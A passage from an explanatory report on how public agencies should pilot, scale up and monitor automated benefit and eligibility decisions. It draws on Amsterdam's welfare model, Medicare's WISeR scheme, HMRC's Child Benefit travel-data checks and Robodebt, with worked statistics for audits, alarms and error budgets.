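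Researchers in medicine justify randomised trials by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better for the patient. A welfare pilot needs the same uncertainty about what is better for the applicant. Amsterdam could claim this, since its caseworkers were also wrongly flagging people and the model might have done so less often. A trial expected to benefit only the treasury doesn't meet this condition. Even with equipoise, the agency still has to tell people that they are in a trial, let them ask for an ordinary caseworker, and compensate anyone whose payment is delayed by a wrong flag.

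### Going back to the caseworkers

Stopping was the right decision because the model was sending more people to investigators without finding faulty applications any more reliably. The process the city already knew was the safe default.

The city's own tests showed that this process was also biased, against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to it was itself a decision, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old system discriminated, and added that the Council had always said so. There are grounds for a higher standard, because a model's mistakes are common-cause errors. That justifies caution about the model, but it doesn't excuse leaving the caseworkers' process as it was.

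Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times. In a draft letter from about 2024 answering a council motion on the subject, the city listed its safeguards: a human decision, a check by a second person, optional training, and a policy of not recording religion or origin. None of these safeguards measures bias, and not recording religion or origin makes bias harder to measure. A second checker with the same habits as the first will usually approve the same mistakes.

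De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. The city could have run the model in shadow for that time, keeping caseworkers in charge and comparing their decisions with the model's to find and correct errors in both. That would have met the objection to the live pilot, though not de Zwart's objection to scoring people. Familiar processes can also do harm for a long time when nobody tests them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published in 2025, describes a simple rule-based risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023, far longer than the few months Amsterdam's model was live. The profile contributed to indirect discrimination throughout a check on students' grants.

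### Medicare's live experiment

The American WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model has the comparison group that Smart Check lacked, but its designers took far more risk with its patients. Since 1 January 2026, traditional Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with AI tools. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a human clinician must review every denial and that the model will run until the end of 2031.

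The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) did not randomise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, it chose states that evaluators could compare with others in the same claims-processing region. Evaluators usually subtract the change in the comparison states from the change in the pilot states. If injections fell by 12% in Ohio and by 4% in its comparison states, they would credit WISeR with a fall of 8 percentage points. This method accounts well for national trends, but with six states, one unusual local event can distort the result. It also doesn't measure whether the patients who went without injections needed them. Independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample of denials to find that out.

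The pilot is also much larger than a first trial needs to be. The six states have 6.4 million Medicare beneficiaries, although in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest first-year effect because relatively few of them use these services.

The payment scheme is the most troubling part of the design. A company may earn money for each request it rejects as failing Medicare's coverage rules, based on the average cost of the service. CMS pays nothing if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or the patient wins an appeal, and companies must meet performance standards. But if a company wrongly rejects 1,000 requests and doctors and patients get 300 of them overturned, it can still be paid for the other 700. Wrongful refusals that are never overturned look like good performance, as they do in the SNAP error rate, which ignores families whom a state wrongly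 refuses. The quality adjustments might offset this, but only if they detect such refusals.

The first results have come out largely through a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the programme, sued for the records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises about 1,000 pages of them as showing widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) highlights 5,944 denials and one wait of 83 days. A count of denials can't show whether the system works without the number of requests and the share of denials that were wrong.

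The letters that CMS sent to its contractors are more informative. In February the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all, and the Ohio company had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. The companies that replied in the released records blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether anyone lost necessary care.

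A few weeks of shadow running on real requests would have exposed most of these failures, which were in portals, letters and queues, without delaying patients' treatment. CMS could then have begun with a few hospitals in each state. Instead it threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio company while the approval requirement stayed in place for patients. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's ban on funding stalled. The stopgap law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

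## Expanding from a pilot to full service in stages

A staged rollout expands a system in steps of limited size, and each step begins only after the previous one has met set conditions. Website engineers call the first step a canary release. They might send 1% of visitors to a new version of a site and compare its error rate with the old version's. As long as the new version does no worse, they raise its share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%. If it does worse, they return everyone to the old version.

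Website engineers may need to wait only an hour between steps. Mistakes in benefit decisions take much longer to show, so an agency has to set its cap and its waiting period together:

people affected before the first results = new cases a week × weeks until results arrive

If results take eight weeks, a system that opens 250 cases a week affects 2,000 people before anyone knows how well it works. At 5,000 cases a week, it affects 40,000. The agency can also set the size of each step by the harm it will accept. If a pilot suggests that 39% of flagged people are entitled to their benefit, and the agency will accept at most 200 mistaken suspensions in a step, the step can include about 510 cases (200 / 0.39). The agency then has to stop opening cases until the results arrive.

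A staged expansion also needs written conditions for the next step, and a rule that any change to the process requires new approval. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, had no clear arrangement for approving such changes when it expanded its checks on Child Benefit in 2025.

### The Child Benefit pilot

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after HMRC accepts a claim for a newborn it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years.

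The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families in the Home Office's travel records. Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who booked a flight but never took it. Flight records also miss anyone who came home by ferry, by train or across the land border from Ireland. HMRC knew the data had gaps, and the Home Office had advised it that travel records alone could not prove where someone lived.

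The law that allowed the two departments to share data required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as a death or an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then searched PAYE payroll records for signs that the others still had jobs in the UK, and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656.

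In the pilot, HMRC suspended each family's Child Benefit payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof of residence. People who did not reply lost the benefit. HMRC eventually judged 2,245 of the 3,656 families ineligible, or 61%, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the full scheme would save £14 for every pound it cost.

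By the same figures, HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. An agency with an error budget would have had to count every one of them as an error. HMRC instead treated the high share of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments before seeing any evidence from the family. In its equality assessment, it acknowledged that some eligible claimants would have to prove their entitlement, and called this a "small additional administrational burden".

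The pilot also showed signs of a problem in Northern Ireland, where many families fly home through Dublin. *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, reports that only 28 of the families the pilot flagged there had left the country. In the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), the transcript of a January hearing, Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, says the pilot included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the problem to become apparent.

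The 140 cases from Northern Ireland were more than enough to reveal the problem. If families there had been eligible at the same rate as in the pilot as a whole, about 55 of the 140 would have been eligible, with a standard deviation of 6. The actual number was about 110, which chance cannot plausibly explain. HMRC could have found this simply by breaking its results down by place of residence.

### Three changes before the rollout

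HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025 with a process that differed from the pilot in three ways. After the rollout went wrong, HMRC changed the process again and restarted in March 2026.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout | 2026 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for UK employment | Before contacting the family | At the end of the enquiry | Before contacting the family |
| Letter to people who had travelled to Europe | 6 pages | 14 pages, with over 70 questions | Short form first |
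| Period of travel data | 12 months | 5 years | Not stated; now includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payments during the enquiry | Stop at once | Stop at once | Continue for at least a month |
| New enquiries | 3,656 in all | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first |

HMRC moved the employment check because of staffing. It had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for newcomers to do at the start. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that the aim had been to streamline the process. He said the judgement that this would have no material effect was "the wrong one".

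HMRC could have estimated the effect from its own pilot. Without the check, it would also have suspended payments to the 527 eligible families with UK jobs, a 37% increase in eligible families suspended, from 1,411 to 1,938. The eligible share of all those suspended would have risen from 39% to 46%.

HMRC lengthened the letter for a sensible reason. Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty that set the terms of Brexit, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to recognise them. But it sent the 14 pages to everyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. It had not tested the form or asked its own customer service specialists to help design it. HMRC believes most people in the rollout received the form but cannot say how many.

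HMRC did not plan the move from one year of travel data to five. Officials discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants whom the Home Office matched stayed about the same as in the pilot. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family that booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. They received a letter from HMRC on 15 October 2025. A 12-month window would have excluded that booking. Checking the dates of the flagged trips, rather than their number, would have exposed the error on the first day.

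The two deliberate changes came out of a May 2025 workshop attended by operations staff, analysts and policy staff. An internal audit that December found that the scheme had no senior responsible owner (the one official accountable for a project) and no forum to approve the move to full service. Nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

The outside board that oversees data sharing against fraud recommended a wider rollout after HMRC proposed one in June. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes its staff had agreed in May, because it regarded them as internal matters that arose after the data had been shared. The board's remit covered only data sharing, but it told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It now asks each year whether there have been any.

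### Fourteen weeks of enquiries

The National Audit Office published HMRC's weekly figures, which show how quickly the scheme grew.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 219 | 219 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 August | 431 | 646 | 14 | 2 |
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9 |
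| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 7 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |

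HMRC opened 1,999 enquiries in the first seven weeks and 22,171 in the next seven. It kept paying families in about 370 of the later enquiries, at the end of October, so roughly 21,800 families lost their payments in that period.

If HMRC had kept to its early September pace of 268 enquiries a week, it would have opened 1,876 in those seven weeks. By April 2026 it had found 59% of the families in the rollout eligible. If that share applied in every week, the slower pace would have stopped payments to about 1,100 eligible families, compared with about 12,900 at the actual pace. The true share may have varied, since families flagged in August could have differed from those flagged in October. HMRC also later accepted weaker evidence, which may have let some ineligible families through.

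Claimants had a month to reply, and that month had ended for fewer than 1,000 families when HMRC increased its volume of enquiries fivefold in the week of 15 September. HMRC had closed at most 244 enquiries by then, based on the difference between the number opened and the number still active. By the end of the week of 22 September, it had opened almost 6,000. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) says decision-making began in October and gives monthly results from that month.

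The savings forecast gave HMRC a reason to hurry. It was based on finding 20,475 ineligible claims in the 2025–26 financial year, which would take about 33,600 enquiries if 61% of them found one, as in the pilot. HMRC would have to open 960 enquiries a week for the 35 weeks from August to March, more than three times the early September pace. A forecast like this sets a minimum pace, so an agency should keep it provisional until the early steps have produced results.

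### How long the truth took to arrive

The monthly results show how misleading an early look would have been.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
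| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

Families who are still in the country want their money back, so they reply quickly. Those who have left often do not reply, and HMRC has to wait for the deadline before it ends their claims. In December, with more than half of the cases closed, the scheme seemed to be wrong 92% of the time, but the final figure was about 61%. Appeals then moved the results the other way, cutting the ineligible total by about 300 between February and July.

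An agency deciding whether to expand can use the number of families confirmed eligible as a share of all enquiries opened, but not as a share of closed cases. The share of all enquiries can hardly fall as more cases close. At the end of November it was 10,800 / 23,800, or 45%, so HMRC could already tell that the rollout was doing worse than the pilot's 39%. Partial results can therefore show that a step has failed, but the agency can't conclude that it has passed until few cases remain open.

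The 650 enquiries HMRC opened in the first two weeks would have made a good first stage. At the pilot's rate, about 254 of those families would have been eligible, compared with about 384 at 59%. The difference of 130 is roughly ten standard deviations, so HMRC could have learned from these enquiries alone that the new process was worse.

The conditions for the next step might then read as follows:

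- Nearly all the enquiries in this step have a final result, and the number of eligible families who lost payments is within the error budget.
- No group, such as people in Northern Ireland, has a much higher share of mistaken flags than the others.
- Every eligible family who lost money has it back within a set number of days.
- The data, checks, letters and staff planned for the next step are the same as in this one.

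Someone not judged on the savings should sign off each condition. That person needs reliable counts, which HMRC lacked. Marks told MPs in January that 17,048 families, or 71%, had proved eligible, and HMRC later revised the December figure to 12,800. Its count of families affected in Northern Ireland rose from 346 to 826, of whom 744 were eligible.

### Noticing and repairing the fault

HMRC monitored how many claims it found to be wrong and how much money it saved. It had no targets for how claimants fared, though it did count their calls. Calls per 100 active enquiries rose from 4 in mid-September to 13 two weeks later, at a time when HMRC expected more calls anyway. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, probably because a few thousand angry families are too small a share of 6.9 million to change the total noticeably.

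HMRC realised around mid-October, about ten weeks after the first suspensions, that it had to act. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer from the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson, adds that ministers heard about the problem in late October. When an MP asked whether it had come up in weekly feedback from the compliance teams, Tomlinson replied that such feedback existed but that HMRC does not routinely publish it.

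HMRC kept opening enquiries after it knew about the fault, including 5,240 in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. It suspended payments to about 5,600 families in that week and the next. If 59% of them were eligible, about 3,300 families lost money they were entitled to. A rule that paused new enquiries when calls passed 12 per 100 would have taken effect at the end of the week of 29 September and prevented about 14,200 suspensions. That threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, but an agency would have to choose one beforehand from the pilot's call rates.

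By the end of October HMRC had stopped opening enquiries, with about 14,700 matches still waiting, less than three weeks' work at the pace it had reached. It taught the new staff a simplified version of the employment check and ran it on the open cases. By mid-November this had led to 5,327 automatic reinstatements, which required nothing from families. Others could confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. HMRC also apologised, set up a dedicated phone team, gave everyone four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored.

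The repair was quick for public administration, and the automatic part was its best feature. But the check could not cover everyone. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* points out that payroll records leave out people who are self-employed or live on benefits, who make up most of the cases.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families waited on average, but Marks's monthly figures give a rough idea. Of the 14,400 families eventually judged eligible, about 11,900 were still waiting for that decision at the end of October, 3,600 at the end of November and 1,600 at the end of December.

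By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63 each, or 22 pence for every eligible family. The total mostly reflects how few people applied, because they had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything. HMRC nevertheless cites it, along with the low number of complaints, as a sign of how claimants fared.

The official counts of those families also differ. The National Audit Office's short summary gives more than 8,000 eligible claimants whose payments stopped without warning. The full report gives a total of 14,156, made up of 8,829 confirmed as eligible and 5,327 whom the employment check cleared.

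### Staff decisions and shared errors

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. It said staff suspended payments by hand, following guidance, and read the evidence claimants sent before making a final decision.

That distinction matters in law, but it did little to limit the errors. Before staff suspended a payment, HMRC had the travel match and a few checks, such as for deaths and existing enquiries. It had moved the one check that might have contradicted the match to the end of the process. Because all the staff worked from the same faulty information, their errors were common-cause errors too. A human decision protects claimants only when the person making it has other evidence and enough time to examine it.

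The legality of suspending first is also disputed. HMRC says the legislation allows it to act when there appears to be a question over eligibility. Law Centre NI, a legal advice organisation in Northern Ireland, calls suspension without adequate evidence "arguably unlawful" and says the disproportionate effect on Northern Irish families may amount to unlawful discrimination.

### What going slowly costs

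A slower rollout costs money because incorrect payments continue. The 2025 rollout found thousands of people claiming a benefit they were no longer entitled to, and HMRC estimates that it saved about £60 million. Each week of delay in finding an ineligible family with two children costs £44.95 at 2026–27 rates.

An eight-week pause before scaling up would have delayed about 19,900 of HMRC's enquiries. If 39% of them concerned ineligible families, HMRC would have paid out an extra 7,800 × £45 × 8, or about £2.8 million, some of which it could later have recovered. That is less than 5% of the estimated savings. If HMRC had stayed at 268 enquiries a week, the backlog would have taken about 74 weeks to clear and cost about £13 million. A cap is worth its cost only while the agency is still learning from it, and it should rise once the conditions are met.

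Most of the saving comes from finding ineligible claims at all, rather than finding them a month sooner. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each of roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, more than two and a half years of payments for two children. This also undermines the case for suspending payments before families respond. Continuing payments for four more weeks would have cost about £1.7 million for the 9,300 ineligible families and given the 14,400 eligible families a month to answer before they lost anything.

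Even if HMRC had recovered none of the extra money, which may be harder to collect from families abroad, the two delays together would have cost £4.5 million. The hurried version saved less than half of the £128 million that HMRC had expected in its first year, because HMRC had to stop and use its staff to undo the damage. That work included more than 22,500 calls from claimants by February 2026.

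### The restart

HMRC began again in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Families now have at least a month to reply before their payments stop, and another month before HMRC ends the claim. HMRC again checks employment at the start, and it asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four. People from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland are no longer included. In a phase HMRC called "hypercare", a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters.

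This is close to a textbook staged rollout, and HMRC doubled the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April. The later steps are less clear. Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July, so it had averaged about 260 a week since mid-April. HMRC had closed only about 650 of them when it declared the phase complete and moved the scheme into normal operation.

Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with 39% in the 2025 rollout. The comparison is weak because five-sixths of the new cases were still open, and HMRC drew badly wrong conclusions from early results last time. Cases where the claimant does not reply now take longer to decide, so the ineligible share could well rise. Marks's letter does not give the figure that matters more to claimants, which is how many eligible families have lost payments under the new process.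 That number ought to be far smaller, because only people who do not reply lose their money, but some letters will get lost and some families will miss the deadline. Advice groups told HMRC that a month was tight, given that its letters can take weeks to arrive.

### Approving every change

The pilot gave HMRC good evidence, but its results did not apply to the rollout, which used a different set of checks, letters, staff and data. Moving the employment check accounts for only part of the fall in accuracy. Based on the pilot's figures, that move should have raised the eligible share to 46%, but the actual share was 59%. HMRC attributes the rest mainly to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the longer data window may also have contributed. Because HMRC made several changes at once and had no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall each one caused.

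Sending every minor change back to a pilot would be unworkable, so the agency should review only changes that could affect who loses something, how much they lose, or how hard it is for them to get it back. New data, a missing check, less experienced staff and a longer form could all do this. The agency can first rerun the stored pilot cases under the new process. In HMRC's case, this would have taken a few days and revealed the extra 527 families. The scheme's owner should then approve the change in writing, and the rollout should return to its smallest step.

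Changes that only protect people can take effect straight away. HMRC was right to introduce phone confirmation in October without testing it, because every day of testing would have left thousands of eligible families without money. But even a good emergency change affects what the results measure. Accepting a phone call as proof probably let some ineligible families keep the benefit, so the 2025 results are a poor baseline for later comparisons.

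HMRC now faces the same kind of decision again. Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024, and is working with the Home Office on ways to make up the difference. One proposal is to extend the period over which the travel data can identify people who have left. It includes two safeguards that HMRC lacked in 2025, one against reopening an absence that predates the claim and one against investigating the same family twice. The longer period would still change who receives a letter, so HMRC should try it on 50 families a week and wait for their answers before applying it to everyone.

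## Noticing that decisions are going wrong

HMRC took about ten weeks to realise that its Child Benefit checks were stopping payments to families who were entitled to them. Nothing had broken down. Staff opened enquiries, letters went out, and payments stopped when the procedure required it. The usual way of monitoring software cannot detect silent failures like this one and Robodebt's.

Uptime monitoring typically sends a system a test request every minute or so and checks that a reply comes back quickly and in the right format. A decision that wrongly cancels a benefit passes that check as easily as a correct one. The slowly worsening credit model in Shelby's example would also pass, as would a model that got worse after its supplier changed it. Shelby expects AI systems to normally fail silently, based on how the models work rather than on a count of incidents.

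Shelby recommends monitoring the data that goes into a model and the calibration of its output. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the claims it scores as 80% likely to be valid are valid. A bank can check this because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. A benefits agency often learns nothing more about a claimant it refused, who may give up, so it has to investigate whether the refusal was right. To do that, it needs a record of the data, rule and software version behind each decision. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking staff why they decided a case, and may struggle with software that doesn't record why a decision was made.

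### Random audits

A random audit is as likely to pick people who would never complain as anyone else, so it gives the best available estimate of the true error rate.

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* audited cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, auditors would find no errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If they check 300 cases and find none, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For other error-free samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

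Most audits will find some errors, and the agency then needs enough cases to estimate the rate:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the rate the agency expects, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 cases. A margin of one point requires about 1,825. The number of decisions the agency makes hardly affects the sample size it needs, because 456 cases are almost as informative about two million decisions as about 20,000.

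These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they caught only 44% of errors, as the experts in the EduPanel experiment did, finding no errors in 300 cases would show only that the error rate was below about 2.3%. Auditors should therefore decide each case from the evidence and the law before they see what the system decided.

Agencies often re-examine only the cases their system flagged, since staff already have those open. This hides wrongful approvals, in which the agency pays someone who is not entitled, and wrongful silence, in which the system fails to act when it should, for example when a family is underpaid. Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 recipients. Auditors check 200 of the flagged cases and find 40 mistakes, which implies about 100 in all. They then check 300 of the 9,500 unflagged cases and find 6 mistakes, which implies about 190. About two-thirds of the estimated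 errors are therefore in cases that an audit of flagged cases alone would miss. The estimate for unflagged cases is rough, since finding 6 errors in a sample of 300 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 70 to 410.

### Appeals and calls

Agencies can count appeals at no extra cost, but appeals greatly understate the number of mistakes. If one wronged person in ten appeals and wins, 50 successful appeals imply about 500 errors. The estimate depends entirely on that rate, which agencies rarely know. In Robodebt, tribunals made 431 decisions that questioned income averaging, while the government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or about one decision for every thousand people. An agency that assumed a rate of one in ten would have estimated about 4,300 victims, a hundredth of the real number. The tribunal count leaves out people who won at earlier internal reviews,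 but there would have to be very many of them to close that gap.

An agency can use its random audit to estimate the share of wrongful decisions that are successfully appealed. If auditors find 23 wrongful decisions among 456, and two of the 23 were successfully appealed, the share is about 9%. With so few cases it could be anywhere from 1% to 28%, so 50 successful appeals could mean 180 errors or 4,700. The audit gives a better estimate of total errors. Appeals are more useful for finding the cause of errors, provided staff record why each one succeeded. For example, five successful appeals involving the same payroll company justify checking everyone that company employs.

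Appeals are also slow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a report on how four Australian agencies respond to tribunal cases, gives a median of 16 weeks from application to outcome for Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits. The number of new appeals is therefore a better early warning than their results. The Ombudsman recommends giving senior executives quarterly figures for overturned decisions, settlements and withdrawals, and found that agencies learned least from the cases they settled. Settlements need to be counted because an agency can improve its tribunal record by conceding the cases it would lose. If 100 people appeal, and the agency concedes 60 cases and loses 8 of the other 40, tribunals overturn only 20% of the decisions they rule on, but 68 of the 100 people get a better result.

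Calls about wrong decisions start arriving within days. HMRC's calls per active enquiry tripled in two weeks, long before most families had a final decision. Staff should count calls per open case, because the total rises whenever an agency sends more letters. But a low call rate is poor evidence that decisions are correct, since some people cannot get through and others pay debts they do not owe because they assume the government must be right.

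### Input data, group differences and test cases

An agency can spot possible problems before it decides any cases by watching for changes in the incoming data. Suppose 4% of claimants had monthly incomes above $5,000 during the pilot, but 7% of this month's 5,000 files do. Chance alone would typically move the figure by about 0.3 points, so something has changed. A payroll company may have started reporting bonuses as wages, or wages may have risen. Staff have to open some files to find out which. This check cannot reveal a bad rule applied to ordinary data, which was the flaw in Robodebt.

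Auditors can also compare error rates between groups, but a general audit contains too few people from small groups. A sample of 456 would include about 46 people from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants. Even if all 46 decisions were correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 6%, so the agency should audit extra cases from small groups. Some gaps will also arise by chance. If the agency compares 20 groups, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. It should therefore audit more people from a group with an odd result before drawing a conclusion. Comparing groups also misses faults that hurt everyone equally, and faults that hurt people with a trait nobody has thought to record, as with the full-time parents in Amsterdam.

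To check for problems between updates, an agency can run the stored cases it uses to compare software versions through the live system every night. If the answers change the morning after a software update, staff know to check the update first. A random set of 200 cases has an 87% chance of including a circumstance that affects 1% of claimants, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects one person in a thousand, so staff should deliberately add unusual cases and one for every past mistake. They should work out the expected answers from the law and the evidence, because answers calculated with the system's own method would not reveal a flaw in that method. Robodebt, for example, would have passed a nightly test if staff had calculated the expected answers by averaging income.

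### Language models as auditors

A language model could check every file instead of a few hundred. The evidence on how reliable it might be comes from other tasks. For example, specialists rejected 9% of AI summaries in the Home Office's 2025 asylum evaluation, and strong models scored between 74% and 77% on Vals AI's 2026 SNAP test.

Suppose a model judged 75% of decisions correctly, and 200 of 10,000 decisions were wrong. It would flag 150 of the wrong decisions and 2,450 correct ones, so only about one flagged decision in 17 would be wrong. At 95% accuracy, it would flag 190 wrong decisions and 490 correct ones. Staff who read those 680 files would find 190 errors, compared with about 14 in 680 files picked at random. Even a mediocre model can help auditors find mistakes. It cannot replace the random audit for estimating how many mistakes there are, because it misses an unknown number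 of them.

An automated checker may miss the same errors that the original system makes. If a system wrongs 1,000 people, a checker that misses 10% of errors leaves 100 cases undetected. A checker that uses the same model or works from the same guidance might miss 60% and leave 600. If the guidance itself is wrong, the checker may miss all of them. A language model that compared Robodebt's debts with the department's procedures would have found that the software had averaged income as the procedures required. Using a different supplier's model may help, but suppliers train their models on much of the same text, and changing the model does not correct faulty guidance.

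An agency can measure this weakness by mixing known wrong decisions into the files. If the model catches 35 of 50, its detection rate is 70%, give or take 13 points. The planted errors should include cases where the official procedure conflicts with the law. Staff should also audit a random sample of the files the model approved.

### Setting alarms and deciding who can stop the system

Like a stopping rule, an alarm needs a trigger that the agency chooses in advance. The agency in the error-budget example allows 200 wrongful decisions among 20,000 adverse ones a quarter. Suppose it audits 100 randomly chosen adverse decisions each week, which takes two full-time staff at 45 minutes a file. The agency can then set a quick alarm for sudden faults and a slow one for gradual decline.

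| | Quick alarm | Slow alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4 or more errors in a week's 100 audits | 21 or more errors in a quarter's 1,300 audits |
| False alarms if the true error rate is 1% | About one a year | About one every ten years |
| Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 2% | 14% each week | 86% by the end of the quarter |
| Chance of an alarm if the rate rises to 5% | 74% each week | Almost certain |

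At an error rate of 5%, the agency wrongs about 77 people a week. The quick alarm has a 93% chance of going off within two weeks. By then the agency will have wronged about 150 people, compared with 1,000 by the end of the quarter. At 2%, the quick alarm would probably also go off at some point in the quarter, but staff could easily mistake it for the yearly false alarm. They could use the slow alarm to tell whether the problem was real.

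Lowering the quick alarm's trigger to 3 errors would raise the weekly chance of catching a 5% error rate from 74% to 88%, but would cause about four false alarms a year. That is reasonable if payments continue during a pause, because a false alarm then only delays savings by a few days. An agency with 20 alarms, each giving one false alarm a year, would have a false alarm every two or three weeks, and staff would learn to ignore them. Only a few alarms should therefore stop the system, and the rest should prompt someone to check some files.

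A quick alarm should pause new adverse decisions automatically. A named duty officer should also be able to order a pause at any time without proving what caused the errors. The officer should work outside the project and have no savings target. Restarting should require a written explanation of the fault and the agreement of a senior official outside the project.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows that detecting wrong decisions achieves little when nobody acts on them. Its software compared a person's averaged income with the income they had reported for each fortnight, and anyone who could not disprove a discrepancy received a demand for repayment. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people often needed old payslips.

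Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, worked full-time for the first half of a tax year, then became a student and claimed a student payment for the second half. The earlier example, of someone who earned $26,000 in six months and appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, follows the same pattern. Suppose this person then became a student and received $500 a fortnight, and the rules reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. The student earned nothing while on the payment and owes nothing, but averaging assigns $1,000 of income to each fortnight, which would reduce the payment to $500 − 0.5 × $850, or $75. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the debt to about $6,080.

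Very few recipients had the steady earnings that averaging assumes. In The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford describes an analysis of benefit records for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had stable incomes across the year. The department could have checked the assumption of steady earnings against its own records before the launch.

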